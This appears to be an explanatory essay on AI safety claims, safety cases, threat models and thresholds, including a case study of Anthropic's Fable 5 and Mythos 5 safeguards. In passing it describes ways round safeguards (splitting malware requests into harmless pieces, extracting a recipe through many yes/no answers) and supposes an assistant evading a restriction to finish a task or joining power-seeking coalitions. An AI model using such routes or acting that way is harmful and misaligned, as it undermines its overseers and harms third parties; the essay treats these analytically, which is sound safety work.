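# Safety claims about AI systems and their threat models, comparison classes and thresholds

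## What a safety claim and a safety case are

A safety claim is a statement that a system is safe, is safe enough, or poses acceptable risk. Engineers have long made such claims about reactors, aircraft and railways, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make them about their models, usually around the time of a release. A safety case, which can support such a claim, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Both use terms from safety engineering that people also use loosely in everyday speech, where a "risk" may be the thing that could hurt someone or the chance that it will.

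### Harm, hazard, threat and risk

The usual reference for these terms is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft technical standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. If a family keeps strong painkillers in the bathroom, the tablets are the hazard, the harm is a poisoned child, and the event to worry about is a toddler opening the bottle. A safeguard (ISO/IEC's term is "risk reduction measure") is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a child-resistant cap, a locked cupboard, or a pack too small to hold a lethal dose. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, for example because someone may leave the cap loose.

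ISO/IEC ranks changes to the design as the best safeguard, followed by guards and protective devices, then instructions to the user, because even good guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. By that ranking, the small pack is the best of the three safeguards, followed by the cap and then the warning on the label.

"Threat" comes from security rather than safety engineering, and it usually implies that somebody intends the harm or is willing to cause it. A visitor who wants to steal the tablets and sell them is a threat, and a child-resistant cap won't stop him. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with what means and access, by what route, and what harm would result. Writers on AI have broadened the term to cover harm that no human intends, including harm from a system's own behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which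 critiques AI safety cases from the perspective of traditional safety engineering, treats the term as roughly the counterpart of ISO/IEC's "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm.

Even the definition of "harm" varies between documents. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) restricts it to adverse effects on people, so a fire that destroys an empty warehouse counts as harm under the ISO/IEC definition but not under the ministry's.

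The term "hazard" also has more than one meaning. Ladkin (1998) observes that a driver would call both a pothole and a child running into the road after a football hazards. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whose textbook *Safeware* (1995) sets out the field's terminology, instead treats a hazard as a state of the system. On her view, the hazard is the state of the car, such as its speed, because neither the child nor the pothole would lead to an accident if the car were moving very slowly.

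Ladkin also built a toy example in which a list of hazards misses most of the risk. Three components each move from state 1 to 2 to 3, one at a time and at random. The first two make up the system, and both start at 1. The third is the environment, which is equally likely to start in any state. A loss occurs when the three are at 1, 2 and 3 in that order. By Leveson's definition, the system is in a hazardous state once its own components are at 1 and 2, because the environment alone can then cause the loss. But if the environment reaches 3 while the system is still at 1 and 1, one step by the system can cause the loss with no hazardous state beforehand. The total probability of loss is 49/162, about 30 per cent. The route that bypasses the hazardous state contributes 13/54, roughly four-fifths of it. The example is contrived, but it seems fair to conclude that a developer who has dealt with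 every item on a list of hazards has not necessarily put a limit on the risk.

Risk itself is, for ISO/IEC, the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". They do not fix how to combine the two. One answer is to multiply. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Terminology* defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm, a notion it traces to a paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre in 1711. In symbols, if the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and severities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then

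risk = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing £10,000 and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing £10 million are the same risk, £10 a year. Many people would disagree and pay more to avoid the second. Feakins and colleagues also note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so a careful release and a reckless one would get the same result.

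### Two definitions of safety

Engineers use two definitions of safety, and the same object can be safe under one and unsafe under the other. The first is Leveson's, which Ladkin quotes: "Safety is freedom from accidents or losses." The second is ISO/IEC's "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" (1990), which the 2014 edition words as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The UK Ministry of Defence uses a close variant that refers to "levels of harm" instead of risk.

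A car with worn brakes that reaches the scrapyard without ever having hit anything was safe by the first definition. It was unsafe by the second, because its owner ran a risk that few people would accept. A well-kept car that crashes because of a rare fault in a new tyre was unsafe by the first definition but safe by the second. The first definition depends on what happens, so nobody can confirm that it is met until the period in question is over. A company about to release a product can promise at most the second kind of safety, because promising the first would mean guaranteeing that nothing will go wrong.

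The second definition has a value judgment inside it, in the word "unacceptable". A toxicologist can measure how many tablets would kill a toddler, and a statistician can estimate how many toddlers a year will find them. Neither figure settles how many poisonings a country should put up with in exchange for cheap painkillers. ISO/IEC are open about this. They define tolerable risk, which they treat as a synonym of acceptable risk, as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and they list cost effectiveness among the things that may determine it. So two people can agree on every probability and every severity and still disagree about whether the product is safe. (Who should make the judgment, and on what grounds, is a separate question.)

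Leveson's definition also requires someone to stipulate what counts as a loss and how large a loss must be to count as an accident. Ladkin thinks there is usually considerable agreement about this, with deaths, injuries, lost money and damage counting as losses. The second definition requires the same stipulations and a judgment about how much loss to allow at what probability.

ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where it adds no information and to state the objective instead. They write that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which is a misunderstanding because every product carries some risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". "Slip resistant" names the specific harm, without implying that the floor-covering also protects against other hazards such as fire.

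### The safety case

The safety case grew out of British nuclear regulation. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, citing the Nimrod Review, a 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft. A new Nuclear Installations Act also passed in 1965, and site licences under it still require a safety case. According to ONR, the British nuclear regulator, a licence holder must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and arrange to review it periodically.

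Other industries adopted safety cases later, after accidents of their own. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, singles out the disasters on the Piper Alpha offshore oil platform and on the railway at Clapham. Both industries had safety standards, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Under the older approach, an operator claimed safety by complying with the regulator's rules. Under a safety case regime, the operator must argue that its particular system is acceptably safe.

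The best-known definition of a safety case comes from British defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry based on the sixth issue of Defence Standard 00-56, defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The 2023 issue drops the word "operating" and adds that the case is "through-life", meaning that it runs from development until the system leaves service. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the term in almost the same words.

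The two occurrences of "given" matter because a system's safety depends on its context. "Context-free safety is impossible to argue", Kelly writes, and he invites the reader to try it for a house brick. A brick is nearly harmless in a wall but can kill if dropped from a roof. Kelly therefore wants every safety case to begin by stating its scope: which version of the system it covers, for what lifetime, and what it leaves out, which might include sabotage.

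A safety case has three parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines them for use with AI. The claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or field data. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

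Kelly's worked example is the control system of an industrial press. The top claim is that the control logic is free of faults. The engineers support it with two arguments, that the system meets all its safety requirements and that the software avoids every hazard they identified. They break each argument into smaller claims until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. One of these is that, after the point of no return, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. The evidence for this claim is a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could produce the event) and the results of tests aimed at that hazard.

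People tend to leave out the argument. Kelly reports safety cases with hundreds of pages of analysis and little explanation of how it relates to the safety objectives, and he adds that an organisation can have a document called a safety case without actually having a safety case. Feakins and colleagues find the same gap in work on AI, citing a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between. A model's failure at a set of hacking tests is evidence, but someone still has to argue that the tests were hard enough, that the model performed as well as it could, and that an attacker with better tools could not get better results from it.

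Researchers disagree about how far the method applies to AI. Lee and colleagues point out that a classical safety case assumes engineers built the system to a specification from components whose behaviour they understand. But developers train an AI model on a simple objective and discover its abilities afterwards, and a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice. Feakins and colleagues put more of the blame on practice. In their view, AI developers mostly argue at deployment that testing turned up nothing bad, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. The two criticisms are connected, because developers who cannot specify a model's behaviour in advance have to rely more on late testing than aircraft engineers do.

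A safety case concerns one system, while a frontier safety framework contains a developer's published rules for assessing and handling severe risks from its most capable models. A framework typically names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards or decisions that follow if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, so a framework can set out when a developer must argue that a system is safe, and the safety case can give that argument.

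### The form of a complete safety claim

Put together, these definitions give a list of what a safety claim has to specify. Written out in full, it has this form:

> System *S*, in deployment *D*, over period *t*, keeps harm *H* arising under threat model *T* at or below threshold *L*, in absolute terms or relative to baseline *B*, with confidence *c*.

*S* and *D* cover the system, application and environment in the defence definition, and *t* is the lifetime that Kelly wants the scope to include. *H* and *T* record which harm is at issue and how it comes about, so a case that excludes sabotage shows the exclusion under *T*. *L* is the limit on the probability and severity of harm, and choosing it involves the value judgment. *B* is needed when the claim is comparative. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often have no settled standard of correct behaviour to test an AI system against,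 so they argue that it is "no worse than baseline". *c* is how sure the speaker is that the rest holds.

A complete claim about the painkillers might be (with invented numbers): "In an ordinary household, over the two years before it expires, this bottle with its child-resistant cap keeps fatal poisonings of children under five who find it by themselves at or below one per ten million bottles, with 95 per cent confidence." This is an absolute claim, so it needs no *B*. It may be false, but a regulator would know what to check, and it clearly does not cover the thieving visitor.

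Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that writes and runs code, and announces, "This coding assistant is safe to release." This fairly ordinary statement fills in the following parts of the schema.

| Place | What the sentence supplies |
|---|---|
| *S*, system | "This coding assistant", without its version or its parts |
| *D*, deployment | "To release", without the users, the permitted uses or the kind of access |
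| *t*, period | Empty |
| *H*, harm | Empty |
| *T*, threat model | Empty |
| *L*, threshold | "Safe" implies a limit but gives no value |
| *B*, baseline | Empty, with no sign of whether the claim is absolute or comparative |
| *c*, confidence | Empty |

Three of the eight places are partly filled and five are empty. The company may well have all eight answers in its internal files. Whether the sentence has any definite content without them is a separate question. A customer who has only the announcement cannot tell whether the company considered a bug that deletes her files, a criminal who uses the assistant to write malware, or both.

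## Whether the claim concerns a model, a system or a deployment

In the company's announcement, a claim about "this coding assistant" could concern at least four things. The first is the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model turns an input into an output. The second is the product, or system, that the company builds around the weights, including standing instructions, filters and tools. The third is a deployment, which is that product as used by particular people under particular access rules, such as forty programmers at a bank or anyone with a credit card. A claim could also concern all the AI systems available to people, because a criminal refused by one assistant can try another.

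A model, a system built on it and a deployment of that system can differ in safety. Suppose a model can produce working malware, the system filters out nearly every request for it, and the programmers at a bank using the system never ask for it. Judged by the risk of malware, the model is unsafe, the system is fairly safe and the bank's deployment is safe. Malware may still spread if a rival sells the same ability without a filter.

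A claim that one deployment is safe doesn't show that all deployments taken together are. If, hypothetically, each of 10 million customers had a one-in-a-million chance each year of the assistant wiping their files, any one customer could reasonably call it safe, but the company should expect about ten such losses a year. They may also happen all at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many applications share one base model, a flaw in it can make them fail together. The same average could mean no losses for 29 years and then 300 in a week.

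### The argument that safety is not a model property

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. They write mainly about misuse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the output.
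2. The model usually lacks those facts, and a person with bad intentions can keep them from it.
3. Without them, the model can only refuse a whole class of requests, harmless ones included, or allow the whole class.
4. So developers cannot leave decisions about misuse to the model, and the main defences have to sit elsewhere.
5. And a question about safety has no answer until someone specifies a context.

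Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. The text of a phishing email can be ordinary, such as a notice about an urgent deadline with a link to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too, so they would rather rely on email scanners and lists of known bad addresses. Disinformation poses a similar problem. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise true news stories for someone who adds the misleading context later.

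The two conclusions rest on different premises. If harm depends on facts outside the output, then a safety question needs a context, which is also Kelly's point about the house brick. Lee and colleagues reach the same view on engineering grounds, because prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' working habits all shape what a model does. The conclusion about where to put defences also requires that the model lacks the relevant facts and that refusing the whole class would sacrifice too much. Whether these two conditions hold varies from case to case.

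Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some of this variation. They accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are unacceptable however they are used. They originally made another exception for nonconsensual sexual images of adults, but withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They add, however, that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing all emails is hard to justify. I think they concede quite a lot here, because it means a model that cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones can still prevent a harm if people can do without the good ones.

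Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thinks some of their points are important and others are incorrect. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment, and a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

That is compatible with the view that safety questions need a context. A foam brick dropped from almost any roof would do less damage than a clay one, so changing the brick can be a sensible safety measure even though "is this brick safe?" has no answer without a context. A foam brick also makes a poor wall, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complain that refusals make models less useful. They also deny that aligning or testing models is useless. The remaining dispute is over how much protection to expect from changes to the model,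 and that probably has no general answer.

There is, however, a stronger sense in which safety could be a property of the weights. Write *R*(*S*, *D*) for the risk from system *S* in deployment *D*. An ordinary safety claim puts a limit on this for one deployment. A claim about the model would be

*R*(*S*, *D*) ≤ *L* for every realistic deployment *D*.

A claim that a model is safe is usually defended with an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. The word "realistic" is needed because almost any model could cause such outcomes if someone connected it to a missile. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, doubt how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands the model's inner workings.

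### Published weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer's filters, account checks and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't protect downloaded copies. Training the model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but anyone who downloads them can train the refusals out. Tse and colleagues write that one person's tampered copy can spread to many others, and that even fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken the refusals.

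The claim has to hold for every realistic use of every version that someone could make with realistic effort. That effort can be large. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk from these models among well-resourced actors.

Open-weight models give both sides of the debate some support. The same weights pose a higher risk of misuse when anyone can download them than when a company hosts them, so the risk can't be judged from the weights alone. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to set lower warning levels for dangerous capabilities. But a developer that publishes its weights controls little beyond which abilities it trains into them and whether it publishes them at all. Most of what it can do is intervene on the model, as O'Keefe recommends, although training the model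 to refuse is one of the weaker interventions.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that open and closed release may not differ much in safety, because the main defences lie outside the model in either case. But they name one advantage of closed models. The company can look back over an account's queries to spot abuse, which is easier than judging one request at a time because an analyst has hundreds of queries to go on.

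### A model that can only answer yes or no

Safety against a particular harm can be a property of the model itself. A clear example is a small network that receives a chest X-ray, outputs only "refer" or "do not refer", and has no tools. It cannot give anybody instructions for a weapon in any deployment, whoever uses it.

For other harms, the context still matters. Whether a patient with a tumour goes home untreated depends on whether a radiologist also looks at the X-ray and whether the patients resemble those in the training data. A single bit of output can open a valve or release a payment if someone connects the model to a system that does so. Safety can therefore be a property of this model for one harm and of its deployment for another.

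The limit on outputs also provides less protection than it appears to if the input is unlimited. If the X-ray network were replaced with a large language model that accepts any question but answers only yes or no, five answers would be enough to identify a letter, because 2⁵ = 32 and the alphabet has 26 letters. A user could extract a 2,000-letter recipe from the model with 10,000 questions, which a short script could ask. A cap of twenty questions a day would stretch this to 500 days, but the cap is an access rule, so the claim would again be about the deployment.

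### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's launch announcement called Fable 5 a model "we've made safe for general use" and said that, without safeguards, people could misuse its abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. "Safe" must therefore describe the weights combined with the safeguards, rather than the weights alone.

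The extra safeguards are mostly classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and risk assessments for both products, contains the following claims.

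| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The strongest abilities that Anthropic has measured | No uplift over Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Without safeguards, significant help to well-resourced attackers, though below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Lower risk than the same product would pose without its classifiers |
| Misaligned behaviour | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | Similar, because the weights are the same |
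| Routes from misalignment to harm | Those that Anthropic assessed for an earlier model, Mythos Preview | Two more, through other AI developers' research and through government decisions |

The claim about hacking concerns the product, Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in attacking a browser component, Mythos 5 captured 78 per cent of the available flags and Opus 4.8 captured 40 per cent. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic therefore infers that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and publishes no separate hacking scores for Fable 5. The inference depends on the classifiers also catching real attackers, and how well they do that was disputed that same month.

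The claim about misaligned behaviour concerns the weights, so Anthropic can test one of the two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and apply the result to the other. Fable 5 has more safeguards than Mythos 5, but its wider access also creates more routes to harm from misaligned behaviour, since other AI developers and governments can use it. Anthropic treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of two models when assessing these routes, because Opus 4.8 produces some of its answers.

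The weights matter again in biology. Anthropic believes that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't currently believe that such states are making this a priority. Stolen weights would come without the classifiers or the access rules, so a safety claim about Fable 5 as a product wouldn't cover their use.

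A safety fix can apply to a product rather than to the underlying model. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and it dealt with most of the problem by changing the standing instructions it gives the model on its website. A company that builds its own app on the model writes its own instructions, so it would presumably have to make that change itself.

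The pair largely fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Nobody can tell from a request to find a software flaw whether it comes from a defender or a thief, so Anthropic vets people to find out. It planned a further version for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the hacking safeguards on. For everyone else, it blocks a good deal of legitimate work, and it admits that the safeguards are stricter than ideal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

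But they assumed that a model has too little information to judge a request, and the evidence goes against this. The assumption is plausible for a single email, but less so for a model that works through a long task and can see what it is building. Their argument also requires a sharper boundary between the model and its defences than there is. The first stage of Anthropic's hacking safeguard, which is outside the model, is a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

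### Upstream and downstream safety

Two professional communities work on these different objects. McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, call them upstream and downstream. In upstream safety, developers of general-purpose models assess what a model can do, test it, have experts attack it, and add safeguards, mostly without reference to any particular use. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering. Engineers start from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, work back to the faults that could cause it, and design the system so that no single fault is enough.

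McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

A standard for car electronics lets a supplier analyse a component independently of its use, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor of this kind, on which one of them advised. The analysis had to cover cars with one motor per wheel, cars with one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and cars with motors only at the rear. They found this harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a claim about every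 realistic deployment looks even harder to defend.

The two communities also use very different numbers. A downstream engineer may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while in tests of AI models, tens of per cent of attempts to get round the safeguards have succeeded. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models are unacceptable, because that depends on what they are used for; a successful attack on a model that sorts holiday photos, for example, may not matter.

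They would like to join the two kinds of work in one modular safety case. One module would argue that the whole system, such as a ship with its crew and voyage planner, is safe. A second would cover the model trained for that purpose, and a third the general-purpose model underneath. Findings from upstream tests would become questions for the downstream analysis. If tests show that a model does badly on unfamiliar inputs, the engineers of a self-driving car that uses it could ask whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to cause an unsafe turn. Nobody has yet worked out a systematic way to do this.

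Others doubt that safety work on the model itself can achieve much. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models instead. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to treating safety as a property "of" an AI system. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, where run-down public services and a broken levee both contributed to the deaths, but the authorities responded by spending $14.5 billion on flood defences. This is a good reason to look beyond the model but a weaker reason to ignore it, since the broken levee was also a cause of the deaths.

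### How long a claim stays valid

A claim can be true at release and false a year later. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), divide the argument that an AI system will behave well into two parts. The system has to behave well wherever developers can test it reliably, and it has to keep doing so throughout deployment. They say the second part might fail because the inputs drift away from those in the tests or because something rare and unforeseen happens.

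People can also change the system or its setting. If a company connects a chat model to a command line, an error that once produced only a wrong answer may now delete a folder. In the formula above, a new tool adds deployments to the set that the claim has to cover, so the highest risk in that set can only rise or stay the same. Further training produces a different *S*. New users change *D*, and the bank's forty programmers were a very different population from the general public. Safeguards can change as well. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had to revise the system card because it had changed how one set of classifiers behaved, even though the model's weights were the same.

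According to Lee and colleagues, the justification for a system in classical engineering largely stands until the next design change or certification cycle or, at a British nuclear site, the next periodic review. McDermid and colleagues think that AI models develop too fast for a safety case built around one deployment decision, and that the case has to be updated as the model changes.

Anthropic's rules require it to publish a risk analysis of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For other new models, it can reuse a claim about an earlier one. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on its earlier finding that a more capable model could not automate Anthropic's research. This is reasonable, since a weaker model is unlikely to do what a stronger one couldn't. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model,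 so Anthropic had to assess it directly.

This kind of inheritance works for abilities but not for deployments. Mythos Preview had only a small group of users, so its risk assessment did not cover what might happen inside other AI companies or governments. Anthropic assessed those risks when it released models to the public, but a trigger based on capability alone would not have required this. Nor would it require a new assessment when a model gains a new tool or a new group of users.

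A developer that hosts its model can end the period over which a safety claim has to hold by suspending access. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later announced that it had restored access. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw them, and as Tse and colleagues note, its fixes reach only the people who choose to install them. A safety claim about published weights therefore has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including against tools that don't exist yet.

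## Threat models and what they leave out

Suppose the company with the coding assistant has decided which version to release and to whom. Before it can call the assistant safe, it needs a threat model, which records its decisions about what could go wrong and who or what might cause it.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has five parts: an actor, the actor's skill and resources, their access to the system, the way they use that access to cause harm, and the harm itself. In one threat model for a coding assistant, a criminal with a year's programming experience and £500 buys an ordinary subscription, asks for malware in pieces that each look harmless, and uses it to lock a dental practice out of its patient records. Changing any part can change the risk. A criminal with a stolen copy of the model's weights doesn't have to get past the company's filters, and the same attack on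 a hospital could do more harm.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter list: threat actor, harm vector and target. In its example, an AI system helps someone with a technical background but no security expertise to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.

Skill and resources don't always go together. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides them into technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A retired virologist may have the knowledge but no laboratory, while a wealthy cult may have a laboratory that none of its members can run. Several developers use labels such as "well-resourced", which don't distinguish between these two cases. The company Magic gives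 one of the fuller descriptions Zhang found, of a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing power.

A threat model includes more than a list of hazards. If the hazard is that a model "can find flaws in software", the threat model also describes who could exploit that ability, how they would get access and whom they would harm, such as a criminal who uses a subscription to attack a dental practice. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), many developers' frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover less systematically how people can access it and what it is connected to.

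A use case describes what a product is for, such as helping programmers fix bugs. ISO/IEC's approach to safety also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most AI organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

A test measures what the system does under set conditions, and the threat model determines which conditions are relevant. Zhang asks, for example, whether testers should give a model 5 attempts at a task or 100. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the model has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and about an 87 per cent chance in 100. The lower figure may be right for an attacker who will give up after an afternoon, and the higher one for an attacker who has a month.

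### Misuse, accidents and harmful action by the system

Threat models for AI fall roughly into three families. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm. In an accident, nobody wants harm, but the system or its user makes a mistake. In the third family, the system itself takes a harmful action that nobody asked for.

| Part | Misuse | Accident in ordinary use | Harmful action by the system |
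|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal | A programmer who means no harm | The assistant |
| Skill and resources | The criminal's experience, money and time | The programmer's knowledge and care | The assistant's abilities, running time and number of copies |
| Access | A subscription or a stolen account | A subscription | The tools and permissions it has or manages to obtain |
| Route | Asks for malware in harmless-looking pieces | Asks it to tidy a folder, and it misunderstands | Gets round a restriction in order to finish a task |
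| Harm | A dental practice loses its records | The programmer loses her files | Another company suffers a break-in |

Users' skill raises the risk from misuse but lowers the risk from accidents, since a more skilled criminal is more dangerous and a more skilled programmer is more likely to notice a mistake in time. Safeguards also work differently against the two. A confirmation message that stops 99 per cent of accidental deletions should let through about 1 per cent, but if a filter stops 99 per cent of requests for malware, criminals will look for requests that get past it and share them with each other.

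Traditional engineering has good methods for anticipating accidents. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each thing a system is meant to do and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways it could go wrong. If an AI assistant is meant to "delete the old files", the possible failures include deleting nothing and reporting success, deleting recent files too, and stopping halfway. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such methods come from systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and are harder to apply to general-purpose AI.

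Ordinary use can also cause harm without any obvious malfunction. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, points to AI agents, which act as well as produce text. Recent benchmarks suggest that it is more urgent to ask whether an agent passes on private data it received for a task than whether it recites its training data. For example, an agent booking a hotel room might mention the guest's medical history when it asks for a room near the lift.

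One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as identifying how "threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce catastrophic outcomes. Read literally, this definition covers misuse but excludes the other two families.

Some people prefer not to separate misuse from harmful action by the system. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk drawing on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean giving it an instruction to carry out, and that the two cases will look much the same from then on. He proposes the category of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. Many defences work in both cases. For example, monitoring can catch an agent breaking into a server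 whether or not a person told it to. But vetting customers only helps against misuse, so a developer still has reason to ask whether a person or the system would start the harm.

Ngo also points out that threat models for misaligned AI differ with where the system runs. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas poses a different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people or one used throughout a major military. In the table's terms, these systems may have the same abilities but very different access.

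### Claims against a stated adversary

Computer security researchers make such claims precise by stating which attacker a defence should work against, so that others can try to prove the claim wrong. Machine learning researchers adopted this rule after they had published many defences against small, deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, and others had quickly shown that most of these defences were ineffective. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, blamed much of this failure on poor evaluation and asked for a threat model covering the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

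Without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either trivially easy or impossible to refute. Take the claim "this classifier is robust". If an attacker may do anything, including rewriting the classifier's weights, the claim is false of every classifier. If the defender may dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic, nobody can show that the claim is false.

For images, the attacker's capabilities have a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be an image with correct label *y*, and let *f* be the classifier. The attacker may replace *x* with any *x*′ that differs from it by less than ε, where ε might be a few levels of brightness in each pixel. One measure of the classifier's weakness is then

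average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the largest loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ with distance(*x*, *x*′) < ε ].

The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image, and the defender's score is the average loss that results. Computing this score exactly is usually impractical, so researchers estimate it by attacking the classifier as well as they can. A better attack could therefore refute a defender's claim that the score is below some value.

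An attack outside a claim's stated limits doesn't refute the claim. If a defender claims that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, and an attacker succeeds with a different kind of change, Carlini and colleagues call the result useful research but not a break, because the defence "never claimed to be robust to this type of attack". The result is useful because it may show that the defence has little practical value. A defender can therefore protect a claim from refutation by specifying a weak attacker, but the claim may then be almost worthless even if it is true.

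Carlini and colleagues partly address this by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, apart from any small secret that the defender can easily replace, such as a password or key. Evaluators should also adapt their attacks to each defence, because attacks designed for earlier defences may fail for reasons that a determined attacker would soon get round. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model in the same way, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

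Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit on how much an attacker may change an image is artificial, since real attackers have no reason to respect it. But they think it is useful, because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Resisting small changes doesn't show that a classifier would withstand those attackers.

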